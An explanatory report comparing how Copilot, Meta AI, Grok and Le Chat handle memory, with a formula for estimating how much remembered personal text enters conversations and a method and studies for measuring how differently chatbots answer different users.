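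According to Microsoft's help page on Copilot's privacy controls, as of August 2026, Copilot remembers details that users share, and users can also ask it to remember something specific, such as that they like gardening. It also uses recent conversations to personalize its answers, and users who want to keep a conversation out of this have to delete it. Microsoft doesn't specify how far back "recent" goes, or which information Copilot loads into every chat and which it fetches when needed.

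A separate setting called "Microsoft usage data" lets Copilot personalize its answers with data from Bing, MSN, Edge and other Microsoft products. This data could reveal a lot about what someone looks up and reads, but Microsoft doesn't list what Copilot takes from each product. Edge might contribute every page a person visits or something much more limited. Google lets users choose which of its apps to connect to Gemini, but Copilot's help page describes only one switch for all of Microsoft's products.

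If someone uses Bing to look up low-sugar recipes for their diabetic father, and Copilot can use that search, it may treat the user as diabetic. Gemini made a similar mistake when it treated a brother's concert tickets as evidence of the user's own taste.

When users ask Copilot "What do you know about me?", it replies with a summary of what it remembers. Microsoft suggests asking again to check that a change worked, but an item missing from the new summary may not have been deleted. Microsoft also doesn't say whether the summary covers data from Bing, MSN and Edge.

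Turning off personalization and memory makes Copilot forget what it remembered from conversations, but the conversations stay in the user's history. If the user turns the setting back on, Copilot starts remembering new details. The instructions for disabling memory suggest it is on from the start, but Microsoft doesn't state the default for either setting.

### The separate Copilot for work

Microsoft gives more detail about memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. The company planned to make this memory generally available in July 2025, on by default. The assistant shows the notice "Memory updated" when it saves something. According to Microsoft, it later merges related memories and revises outdated ones. It isn't supposed to save one-off tasks, such as a request for code that sorts data into clusters.

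Microsoft's *MC1158329*, a notice to administrators first issued in September 2025, announced that Copilot would also use chat history to personalize its answers. Employees can avoid this by using a temporary chat, which Microsoft says neither uses nor updates memory.

An employer's administrators can turn memory off for the whole organization. They can also find remembered information with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for searching company records in legal matters. If an employee tells Copilot they are thinking of leaving, the employer may be able to find a memory of it.

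The consumer version of Copilot may work differently from the version for work and school accounts. Microsoft's help page for consumer Copilot says that the page doesn't apply to those accounts.

### What Meta AI learns from social media

Meta began adding memory to Meta AI in late 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). At first, the feature covered details that people shared in one-to-one chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can tell Meta AI to remember something, and it can also pick up details by itself. In Meta's example, it suggests an omelette, the user replies that they are vegan, and it takes this into account in later recipe suggestions.

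In January 2025, Meta also began using information from people's social media accounts to personalize the assistant's answers. TechRadar's *Meta AI is now the friend that remembers everything about you* reported that the changes were coming to the United States and Canada.

MediaPost's *Meta's AI Assistant Makes Recommendations Based On 'Memory'* quotes Meta's example of a user who wants something to do with their family at the weekend. Meta AI might suggest tickets to an event, based on three things:

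| What Meta AI uses | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| The user has a partner and two young children | Meta AI's memory |
| Where the user lives | Their Facebook profile |
| An interest in country music | Short videos they recently watched |

The user told the assistant only about their family. Meta inferred the interest in country music from what the user watched, which is weaker evidence than a remark in a chat. A wrong guess about music does little harm, but the same method could lead Meta AI to treat someone who watches videos about debt as having money problems.

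By March 2026, Meta also listed age, gender and location among the information it used to personalize its AI. Meta says it infers interests from the types of content people view or interact with, including ads. This could reinforce a mistake. If Meta's ad system wrongly infers that someone is interested in camping and shows them ads for tents, viewing those ads may count as further evidence of the interest. Meta AI might then suggest a campsite when the person asks for holiday ideas.

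Meta also combines information across the accounts a person has added to the same Accounts Center, its shared settings page for Facebook, Instagram and other products. Meta's *How we use your information across your accounts in the same Accounts* lists ads and video recommendations as uses. The help page on Meta AI's memory refers to the same arrangement, so the assistant may also use the combined information. That would matter to someone who keeps a separate Instagram account for a hobby or a health condition and doesn't expect it to affect Meta AI's answers elsewhere.

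### Deleting a detail from Meta AI

The Meta AI app has a list of saved details, which is easier to check than Copilot's summary. Users can delete details one at a time or several at once, or tell the assistant to forget something. But Meta warns that Meta AI may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has recently chatted about it. Recent chats can therefore affect answers independently of the list, although Meta doesn't say how many chats the assistant uses or when it reads them.

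Deleting a saved detail presumably doesn't affect interests Meta has inferred from social media. Someone who stops being vegan can remove "vegan" from the list, but if they have watched hundreds of vegan cooking videos, Meta AI might keep suggesting vegan recipes. The help page doesn't offer a way to delete age, gender or interests individually, and directs users to Meta's Privacy Center instead.

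### From chats to advertising

Depending on the region, Meta may also use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the content and ads they see. Microsoft may use Copilot conversations for ads as well. Users can stop Microsoft's use of these conversations for ads by turning off personalization in Copilot, but Microsoft says this doesn't turn off personalized ads based on other data.

A memory design can affect the ads a user sees as well as later answers. A user might be happy for Copilot to remember that they are looking for a new mattress, so they don't have to explain it again, but not want to see mattress ads for a month. In Copilot, the setting that stops conversations from influencing ads also turns off memory. Mistral says that it doesn't use Le Chat's memories for advertising.

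### Grok's memory at launch

xAI added memory to its chatbot Grok in April 2025. MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025), published on 17 April, reported that Grok could recall users' preferences and earlier questions. The feature started as a beta test on Grok's website and in its phone apps, with a version for the social network X to follow.

According to Maginative's *xAI Upgrades Grok with Personalized Memory and Custom Workspaces*, users could see exactly what Grok remembered and delete individual memories in the chat interface. They could also turn memory off in the settings. At the same time, xAI introduced Workspaces, which group chats, files and custom instructions by topic, much like projects in ChatGPT and Claude.

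The beta excluded the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*. Maginative suggested that privacy rules were the likely reason. All of this describes the launch version, and xAI may have changed the design since.

### Le Chat's links to remembered details

Mistral launched Memories in Le Chat on 2 September 2025, in beta for users on every plan. *Make Memory work for you* (Mistral AI, 2025) says that Mistral's users wanted memory to keep to the task, and quotes one who said, "I need a hammer, not a friend."

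Le Chat saves useful details on its own, and users can also ask it to save something. It recalls these details "automatically when they're relevant", according to Mistral AI's *Memories* documentation as of November 2026. This suggests that Le Chat fetches a selection for each conversation, but Mistral doesn't say whether Le Chat also loads anything into every conversation.

Mistral said that Le Chat would show users when it was recalling something, where the information came from and why it was relevant, with a link to the source. This is the most unusual part of the design. Suppose a user once asked for vegetarian recipes for a dinner guest, and Le Chat saved "vegetarian" as a fact about the user. If they later asked what to order for lunch and got only meatless suggestions, they could follow the link to the old chat and see what went wrong.

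Even a complete set of links would show only which memories Le Chat retrieved, not how much each one changed the answer. The links may also have been incomplete at launch, since Mistral AI listed "clearer visibility into what memory was used and when" among upcoming improvements in the same announcement. The November 2026 documentation explains how to view, edit and delete memories but doesn't mention links under answers.

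The Decoder reported that Mistral put its retrieval accuracy at 86%. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT, because an assistant can retrieve the right memory and still give a bad answer.

### Guesses and sensitive details in Le Chat

Mistral says that Memories stores only what users explicitly write, not inferences. In ChatGPT, a request for "bands like Nirvana" led to a note that the user likes Nirvana, which this rule should prevent. Mistral warns that the feature can make mistakes but gives no error rate, so it's unclear how well the rule works. Importing memories from ChatGPT can also bypass the rule, since these may include ChatGPT's guesses.

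Mistral's position on sensitive information appears to have changed. At launch, The Decoder reported that Le Chat would ignore sensitive data. By June 2026, Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* said that the assistant might save health information that seemed useful, such as a peanut allergy that should rule out some recipes. It isn't supposed to save social security numbers or bank details.

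Mistral says it can't yet reliably tell sensitive data from other data, so it requires users to consent to the processing of sensitive data before they can use Memories. This is more candid than promising a filter that may not work, and the sensitive notes that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT suggest that such filters do fail. But Le Chat users have less choice than Claude users, who can have the assistant remember their job and not their health. Anyone who wants Le Chat to remember their job has to accept that it may also save information about their health.

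Memories is off in Le Chat until the user enables it, because Mistral requires consent. Turning it off again doesn't delete saved memories, which users have to clear separately. In Copilot, turning memory off also deletes the saved memories.

### From Le Chat to Vibe

In May 2026, Mistral renamed Le Chat "Vibe" and turned it into an assistant for both office work and programming (Patience, 2026, *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*). On 22 September, it began merging the Chat and Work tabs. According to Mistral AI's *Vibe*, free, Pro and Team accounts move first, and large organizations have six months to follow.

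Memories belongs to the old Chat tab and disappears with it. Mistral AI says its replacement, Knowledge, stores "a broader range of information". The company also says users keep their plan, history and settings in the merge, but it doesn't list saved memories, so anyone who has carefully edited theirs may want to export them first. People choosing Vibe now may want to check whether Knowledge shows its sources and whether it is also off by default, because the rules for Memories may not apply to it.

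### The four designs compared

The Copilot, Meta AI and Le Chat columns are based on the companies' own descriptions, and the Grok column is based on press reports from its launch. "Unknown" means these sources don't settle the point.

| | Copilot, August 2026 | Meta AI, March 2026 | Grok, April 2025 | Le Chat's Memories, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory launched | By May 2025 | Late 2024 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
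| Who decides what to save | The user or Copilot | The user or Meta AI | Unknown | The user or Le Chat |
| Uses past chats automatically | Yes, recent ones | Recent ones, at least sometimes | Yes | Saved details, yes; full chats, unknown |
| Loaded in every chat | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fetched when needed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Saved details, when relevant |
| Information from outside the chats | Bing, MSN, Edge and other Microsoft products | Profile, location and social media activity | Unknown | Memories the user imports |
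| What users can see | A summary, if they ask | A list of saved details | What Grok remembers | A list of saved details |
| Shows which memories an answer used | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Promised in 2025; current state unknown |
| On by default | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

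## How much user-specific text each design puts into a conversation

Anyone comparing two assistants can estimate how much remembered text each one gives the model before reading a single answer. The estimate has two terms, one for text that is always there and one for text that arrives only in some conversations:

expected memory load = A + p × r

A is the number of tokens that load in every conversation, p is the chance that a conversation includes a fetch, and r is the number of tokens a fetch returns. If an assistant always loads 300 tokens and fetches another 1,000 in one out of five conversations, its expected load is 300 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 500 tokens.

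### How to make the count

1. Write down the date, the plan and the memory settings, since all three can change the result.
2. List the text that loads every time, such as saved facts, a background profile and any log of recent chats. Divide the number of words by 0.75 to get tokens.
3. Open a few dozen new chats on ordinary tasks and record how many include a fetch. This gives p.
4. Estimate how much text comes back in the chats that do. If the model searches more than once in a chat, add the results together. This gives r.
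5. Apply the formula, and report the share of chats that contain any personal text next to the average.

Custom instructions should be counted separately because the user writes them, but they can add a lot of text. ChatGPT's free plan allows 1,500 characters, which is roughly 375 tokens at about four characters per token.

Finding all the always-loaded text is the hardest step, and checking the settings page isn't enough. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial assistants retain about people, found that ChatGPT's memory page displayed 39.8% of the personal attributes in the test and Claude's displayed 25.3%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Asking about one attribute at a time revealed 21.2% more on average than the memory pages did. But such a question may trigger a search of old chats, so the extra attributes may not have been in the context beforehand.

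Text that the model prints from its own context gives a better estimate, as long as the count includes all of it. The log of recent chats that Rehberger found in ChatGPT listed about 40 conversations. If each entry included 50 words of the user's messages, the log would add about 2,700 tokens on top of the profile.

It is easier to estimate p when the product shows its searches, as Claude does. Even then, if 5 of 50 chats include a search, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

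### Four designs compared

The comparison below covers four memory designs: a list of saved facts, a long profile, a short profile with search, and search with nothing preloaded. Only two of its six inputs are reported figures.

| Input | Value | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved facts on the list | 33 | Assumed |
| Tokens per saved fact | 15 | Assumed |
| Length of the long profile | 4,000 tokens | Reported for ChatGPT |
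| Length of the short profile | 1,000 tokens | Reported for Claude's daily summary |
| Chance of a fetch (p) | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Tokens returned (r) | 2,000 | Assumed |

With these inputs, the formula gives:

| Design | Always loaded | Added by fetching, on average | Expected load | Conversations with personal text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000-token profile | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 100% |
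| 1,000-token profile with search | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 33 saved facts | 495 | 0 | 495 | 100% |
| Search alone | 0 | 200 | 200 | 10% |

On average, the long profile puts 20 times as much user-specific text into a conversation as search alone does. The first three designs add such text to the same share of conversations, and only search alone adds none to most conversations.

Search alone adds an average of 200 tokens about the user per conversation, but nine out of ten conversations get none and the tenth gets 2,000, four times as much as the saved list. The fetched text arrives partway through the conversation, so it can't affect what the assistant wrote before the search.

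The 100% figures assume that memory is on and the assistant has saved something. In the study by Dash and colleagues, 15 of 80 ChatGPT users had no saved entries. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports at least one note for 766 of about 1,200 people who donated their ChatGPT data. For people with nothing saved, a saved list would have added no text.

Many products combine these designs, so their token counts add up. In the spring of 2026, a paying ChatGPT user could have a saved list (495 tokens), a profile (4,000) and a search tool (200), for a total of 4,695 tokens using the figures above.

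### How good the assumed numbers are

Thirty-three notes is close to the average of about 32 in the study by Dash and colleagues, but it may be high for a typical user. The 766 people in Garimella's study had 12,112 notes, about 16 each. Part of the difference may be because Garimella counted unique notes, while Dash and colleagues' count can include changes to older ones.

Fifteen tokens per note may be a slightly low estimate. Dash and colleagues give seven notes as examples of psychological information, and these average about 14 words, or 19 tokens. They aren't a random sample, and a note can be as short as "User likes Nirvana". At 19 tokens each, 33 notes would total 627 tokens, which wouldn't change the order of the four designs.

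The nearest outside evidence for p comes from *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion app. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. If every message had the same independent chance of depending on something outside the thread, about 10% of three-message conversations and 29% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one such message. So 0.1 is a reasonable guess for p in short chats but low for long ones.

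But p measures how often the assistant retrieves memories, which may have little to do with how often they are needed. The detectors that Behnam and colleagues tested barely beat chance at recognizing when past information mattered. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of over-personalization, found that research memory systems retrieved many entries even for questions unrelated to earlier topics. If a product automatically retrieves memories for every message, p is close to 1.

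The assumed 2,000 tokens per fetch is probably low for some products. Kim's estimates for Claude imply 2,500 to 10,000 tokens for a search with five results. *Reglos* (2026) describes a research agent with its own memory system. The agent fits the 45 highest-ranked items into 8,100 tokens and raises both limits when a question requires a complete list.

### How the ranking moves as searches become more common

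The next table keeps r at 2,000 tokens and changes only the chance of a fetch.

| Design | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000-token profile | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000-token profile with search | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 33 saved facts | 495 | 495 | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| Search alone | 0 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
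| Share of conversations with personal text, search alone | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Search alone adds more text on average than the saved list once more than about one conversation in four includes a fetch. It always adds less than the short profile with search, which has the same fetches plus 1,000 tokens. The long profile adds the most text even if every conversation includes a fetch.

That last result depends on r. If r is the 8,100 tokens that *Reglos* allows, search alone adds more text than the saved list once p exceeds 0.06, and more than the long profile once p exceeds 0.49. The short profile with search adds more than the long profile once p exceeds 0.37. An assistant that loads nothing in advance but retrieves 8,100 tokens in half of all conversations could therefore use more personal text, on average, than ChatGPT's reported profile does.

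If the long profile also had search, with the same p and r, its load would always be 3,000 tokens larger than the short profile's. A designer who wants less personal text in the average conversation can shorten the profile, make the model search less often, or return shorter excerpts. To increase the share of conversations with no personal text, the designer has to stop loading the profile by default and make the model search less often.

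### Where current products fit

Both profile lengths come from Khemani's observations up to mid-2026 and may be out of date. OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users more memory capacity in June 2026 but did not say how many tokens. Only a few organizations still have Claude's 1,000-token summary.

The missing information about how much topic text Claude currently loads could change its place in the ranking. Anthropic describes the topic files as short and writes that Claude "starts from what it already knows about you", which suggests that at least some text loads at the start. Suppose a user has 20 topics of 150 tokens each. If Claude reads them all every time, it loads 3,000 tokens before any search, more than anything in the comparison except the long profile. If it loads only a list of five-token titles and opens two topics in 30% of conversations, the titles take 100 tokens and the opened topics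 add an average of 90, for an expected load of 190 tokens, slightly less than search alone.

Both versions would still put some personal text into every conversation, because even a title such as "Wedding in June" is personal. On the free plan, Claude can't search past chats, so the amount of personal text depends entirely on how topics work.

The amount for Gemini is harder to estimate because it is unknown how long its profile is, how often it fetches data and how much each fetch returns. Its context limit of a million tokens only sets an upper bound. Venkatachary writes that the system distinguishes general questions from personal ones, so p is presumably below 1 for data from connected Google apps. But if Gemini's background profile loads every time, even a general question comes with personal text.

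### The most an answer can reveal about the user

Information theory sets a limit on how strongly memory can tie an answer to a particular user. One bit, the unit of information, is enough to answer a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half.

Suppose eight people ask an assistant for a dinner recipe in exactly the same words. Its memory contains only whether each person is vegetarian, and four of them are. Someone who sees a recipe might be able to tell that it was written for a vegetarian, which narrows eight people down to four. However elaborate the recipe is, it can't narrow them down any further, because the model had only that one bit of information about who was asking.

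The general rule is the data processing inequality. For a fixed message, if memory is the only input that differs between users, then:

information about the user in the answer ≤ information about the user in the memory text

The model's own randomness doesn't help, since two answers that differ by chance reveal nothing about who asked.

With search alone, a conversation without a search contains no memory text, so the limit there is zero. Averaged over conversations, the limit becomes:

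information about the user in the answer ≤ p × information about the user in the fetched text

This version assumes that the decision to search depends only on the message. That is safe at the start of a conversation if the model has no other information about the user. The assumption fails if a profile influences the decision, because then the fact that a search happened also reveals something about the profile.

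A single value of p also hides large differences between messages. A request to convert inches to centimeters should almost never lead to a search, while "What was that lentil curry we came up with?" almost always should. A design that relies only on search can therefore keep a user's history from affecting some kinds of answers while letting it fully affect others.

The share of conversations that contain user-specific text also limits how much memory can change answers. If 10% of conversations include a fetch and nothing else differs between users, memory can change the answers in at most 10% of conversations. In an always-loaded design, the share is 100%, so it sets no useful limit.

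In real products, memory is rarely the only text that differs between users. The context that Willison got ChatGPT to print included the age of his account and the version of his phone app. Custom instructions also vary. Applying the limit to a real assistant means counting all of this text, including the parts that no memory setting controls.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 remembered details per user, in which an observer tried to tell from a model's output whether a particular detail had been in its context. Details could leak even when they were irrelevant to the task and the model didn't repeat them. For example, an answer that never mentions the user's home town may still differ slightly because the town was in the model's context.

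### Why length is a poor guide to effect

About 30 bits are enough to single out one person among 900 million, because 2^30 is just over a billion. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT has "hundreds of millions" of users, but the exact number makes little difference, since 500 million would take 29 bits.

Even a short profile can hold far more than that. If each token carried just one bit, a 1,000-token profile could hold 1,000 bits, and the list of 33 saved facts could hold 495. Any of the always-loaded designs could in principle identify the user completely, so the information limit doesn't distinguish between them. With search alone at p = 0.1, the limit is 30 bits in conversations with a search and zero in the rest, for an average of 3 bits.

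Actual notes use some of this capacity on trivia, but a few specific ones may be enough to identify someone. Garimella gives three invented examples: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is pregnant with their second child. The three notes total about 28 tokens, and Garimella thinks two LinkedIn searches would probably find the person. Among 577 real users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. These percentages are rough because they come from a quick first analysis.

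Text that identifies someone doesn't necessarily change the answers they get. The following invented examples show how little length has to do with it:

| Remembered text | Approximate tokens | Requests it could affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wants blunt answers" | 4 | Almost all |
| "User is vegetarian" | 4 | Food, restaurants, some travel |
| "Account is 140 weeks old" | 7 | Almost none |
| 600 words of travel history | 800 | Mostly travel |

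The travel history would probably identify the user, and few people share an exact account age, but many people want blunt answers. That preference takes four tokens and can change the tone of every chat, while the 800 tokens of travel history are useful mainly in chats about travel, which might be 5 of the user's next 100.

Experiments support this. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), adding the single line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the remembered text made all five models tested leave out decision-critical information more often. For one model, the share of answers with such an omission rose from 16% to 64%.

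*Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory* (Taylor, 2026) describes a similar effect from a 64-word Kanye West quotation (about 85 tokens) in Taylor's custom instructions. The quotation was about making things "as dope as possible", and ChatGPT referred to it in nearly every chat, including ones about debugging Python code. When Taylor later turned on memory, which presumably added much more text, he noticed no major problem at first. Then he asked about barbecue ribs and got ideas for a "Hoboken Dinner", named after the city he had just moved to. This is one person's impression, but unlike a home town, an instruction about style has an obvious way to affect every answer.

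A short fact can also affect responses where it isn't relevant, such as a recipe or a holiday plan. One problem Google found with Gemini, according to Venkatachary, is that a single email about someone's job may lead the model to build its responses around their being a software engineer.

*MemTrapBench* (2026) varied the amount of memory text, using memories written to mislead models. The average score was 92.29% with no memory, 36.03% with the first quarter of the text and 31.05% with all of it, so more than nine tenths of the drop came with the first quarter. With harmless memories instead, the average was 94.39%, slightly better than with none. These results are good evidence that the content of memories can matter much more than their quantity, but the benchmark is designed to cause failures, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary use.

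The wording around the remembered text can also affect how often models use it. When Behnam and colleagues changed the label on a set of messages from "earlier messages" to "memories", the rate at which models referred to them rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. The rate rose even for requests that didn't call for any history. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on long-term memory, includes a much larger change in wording. One set of instructions tells the model to ignore all memories by default, and another tells it to use them to personalize every response. A user's profile adds the same number of tokens to the context under either set.

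## Measuring how differently an assistant treats different users

Two people who ask an assistant the same question usually get somewhat different answers, but so does one person who asks twice, because a language model's word choice is partly random. To measure how much of the difference between people comes from the assistant's memory of them, a researcher has to ask the same questions several times from each of several accounts, then count how often the answers differ between accounts and within the same account.

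### A procedure for measuring divergence

1. Choose the messages in advance, and include some for which memory should be irrelevant, such as unit conversions.
2. Use several accounts with different histories but the same plan, model, location and custom instructions.
3. Send each message about five times from every account, always in a new chat, and finish within a few days so that a product update doesn't interfere.
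4. Do the same with memory off.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as the same answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the same letter. For a list of films, it could be the share of titles that two lists have in common.
6. Work out how often two answers from the same account agree, and how often two answers from different accounts agree.

Behavioral divergence is then:

divergence = agreement within accounts − agreement between accounts

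Suppose a group of people ask an assistant whether to lease or buy their next car. Two answers agree 90% of the time if they come from the same account and 80% of the time if they come from different accounts. The divergence between users is the 10-point difference between these rates. The 20% disagreement rate between accounts overstates it, because a single user who asks twice gets conflicting advice 10% of the time, even though nothing about that user has changed. If the assistant's answers didn't depend on who was asking, answers from different accounts would also agree 90% of the time.

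That average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the assistant tells most users to buy about 95% of the time. Two answers to the same user will then agree about 90% of the time. If it tells about one user in 15 to lease, also about 95% of the time, agreement between accounts falls to 80%. The average doesn't show that a few users usually get the opposite advice from everyone else, so results for individual accounts are worth reporting too.

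Memory may not be responsible for all 10 points, because accounts can also differ in ways that no memory setting controls. The memory-off condition measures this, as in these invented figures:

| | Agreement within accounts | Agreement between accounts | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory on | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Memory off | 91% | 88% | 3 points |

Here memory accounts for 7 of the 10 points.

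Repeating a question with memory on is a problem because the assistant may remember the earlier attempts. ChatGPT's personalized temporary chats avoid this. Claude and Gemini have no documented equivalent, so with them it is safer to send the messages in a different random order for each account.

Ten accounts with five repeats each give 100 within-account pairs and 1,125 between-account pairs for every message. All of these pairs come from only ten users, and the margin of error should reflect that.

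### 800 people and their own accounts

The largest test on real accounts took place in April and May 2025, when Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users ask their own accounts 13 questions and paste the answers into a survey. The journal *Patterns* published their paper, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, that December as *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*.

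The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific and paid them $12 an hour. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the sample. About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account and others because the chatbot was slow. The people who stayed may have been more comfortable with chatbots than most.

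| Type of question | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice science questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge | 2 | Which DNA segment shows both a point mutation and a deletion? |
| Moral judgments from a test called ETHICS | 2 | Is it acceptable to skip a spelling test because the students played soccer at recess? |
| Requests for five recommendations | 9 | Films, haircuts, restaurants, companies, credit cards |

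Participants had to start a new chat for each question, and they asked each question only once. ChatGPT users got GPT-4o mini and Gemini users got Gemini 2.0 Flash, both small models by the standards of late 2026.

The researchers compared these answers with answers from the same models through the programming interface, or API, which lets software query a model directly. An API request contains nothing about a user unless the developer puts it there. They ran it in four ways:

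- with the question alone
- with a random conversation from WildChat placed before the question
- with a WildChat conversation chosen for its relevance to the question
- with an invented profile of the user, such as a mayor who cares about public health, followed by five personal details such as "I have eight grandchildren"

For the open questions, recommendations were more varied on real accounts than through the plain API on all nine topics, for both products and by all three measures of variety. These measures included the number of different options and the share of answers covered by the five most popular. When asked which companies the user might like, the API suggested Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% on real accounts. Among the simulated users, only those with invented profiles got answers as varied as the real users' answers, and often more so.

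The factual questions also produced a wider spread of answers. On one of the two science questions, real users collectively received all four possible answers, including some the plain API never gave. The moral questions were less informative because they allowed only two answers. The researchers chose questions that the API already answered inconsistently, so the result is weak evidence about questions with an obvious answer.

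They also ran 514 MMLU questions through the API for ten simulated users. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs of the plain model. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user with a chat history an answer that hadn't appeared in ten plain runs. Some of these answers would have appeared by chance, since an answer with a 5% probability has about a 24% chance of being absent from ten runs and then appearing in the next ten.

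### Which memory features were active

*Personalization Double Binds*, a companion paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues on the same field data, reports that ChatGPT's saved facts were on for all 400 ChatGPT users, but only 238 had any. Most participants hadn't curated their saved facts, since 68% didn't know the list existed. Some paying users may also have had the background profile that OpenAI launched that April. The researchers describe Gemini's active feature as personalization from the user's Google search history.

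Custom instructions were also active, and the survey invited ChatGPT users to fill them in before the test. In total, 251 of the 400 reported giving ChatGPT their name there, so more people had custom instructions than had saved facts. Some of the differences between users may therefore come from text they had typed a few minutes earlier.

The researchers asked for links to some of the chats, which were meant to be fresh, and checked a random sample of 50. Of the 32 usable links, four showed earlier messages in the same chat. Someone who had just asked about dinner cuisines could therefore have got matching restaurant suggestions even if memory played no part.

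Asking the chatbot what information it had didn't reliably show which information it was using. When participants asked "What is my name?", ChatGPT replied that it didn't know in 39% of the cases where they had put their name in custom instructions. It also answered with a name for 36 people who hadn't put one there, and 15 of those names were wrong.

### What the chat interface changes with memory off

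The field study compared personal accounts in a chat interface with direct API access. A later audit found that the interface matters even without memory.

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface, within seconds of each other. (Jennifer Wang led the audit, and Angelina Wang led the field study.) They used new accounts, switched off memory and the other visible personalization settings, and opened a new chat for every question. They disabled tools such as web search, or told Gemini not to use it. They ran each question five times.

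On average, the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the chat interface. It was also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the chat interface.

| Model in the chat product | API's lead in accuracy | API's lead in agreement on repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
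| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Some gaps are much larger than the averages. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API, and its answers to repeated questions were 18 points less consistent.

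The companies' system prompts seem to explain much of the inconsistency. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these prompts to the API requests, agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, and the difference from the chat interface was no longer statistically significant. The accuracy gap hardly changed, and adjusting the API's randomness settings didn't reproduce it either. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API used exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap could be a difference between models.

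This confounds any measurement of memory that uses the API as the baseline. In the car example, answers from one account agreed 90% of the time. If the same model agreed with itself 92% of the time through the API, an experimenter who used that figure would report a divergence of 12 points instead of 10. The extra 2 points would come from the interface, which is the same for everyone.

The audit also gives a rough baseline for accounts with memory off. On 200 questions about social bias, three ChatGPT accounts scored between 90.7% and 93.9%. For each of two Claude models and one Gemini model, three accounts scored within 1.2 points of each other. None of these differences was statistically significant. But all the accounts were new and shared a network. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar answers, because two accounts can miss different questions and still get the same score.

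### How much of the field study's conclusion survives

The audit weakens the factual result most. Real users got a wider spread of answers to two science questions than the API gave, but this could happen if the chat interface were slightly less consistent than the API, even if it treated everyone alike. Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the spread to personalization, but their field data can't rule out this simpler explanation.

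The results on the open questions are harder to explain away, because Tesla's share fell by 58 points, far more than the typical gap in the audit. But the two figures measure different things, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. The audit covered test questions with set answers, on models about a year newer. A system prompt could also make ChatGPT less likely to suggest car companies to anyone, which would lower Tesla's share without making any two users' answers differ more.

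A more basic limitation is that each participant asked each question only once. Two very different situations could produce Tesla's 35%:

| | Agreement within accounts | Agreement between accounts | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% of users always get Tesla, and the rest never do | 100% | 54.5% | 45.5 points |
| Every user gets Tesla 35% of the time | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0 |

In both cases, answers from two different users agree about Tesla 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). The field study's results are therefore compatible with anything from no divergence to a great deal. A second attempt by each user would have made it much easier to tell the two cases apart.

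The simulated users partly address the confound. They all used the API rather than a chat interface, and adding an invented profile still made recommendations much more varied. Text about a user can therefore have an effect as large as the one seen on real accounts. But the profiles were vivid and accompanied every question, while 162 of the real ChatGPT users had no saved facts. The simulations therefore show only that memory could have caused the variety on real accounts.

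Patterns across groups of users are better evidence, because neither chance nor a uniform interface effect should produce them. Wang and colleagues found in the companion paper that both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. After they excluded answers that listed only chain restaurants, 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant answers and 81% of Gemini's were local to the user. The assistants treated users differently in at least some cases, but the restaurant answers probably depended more on location data than on memory, and the haircut recommendations could reflect a name in custom instructions.

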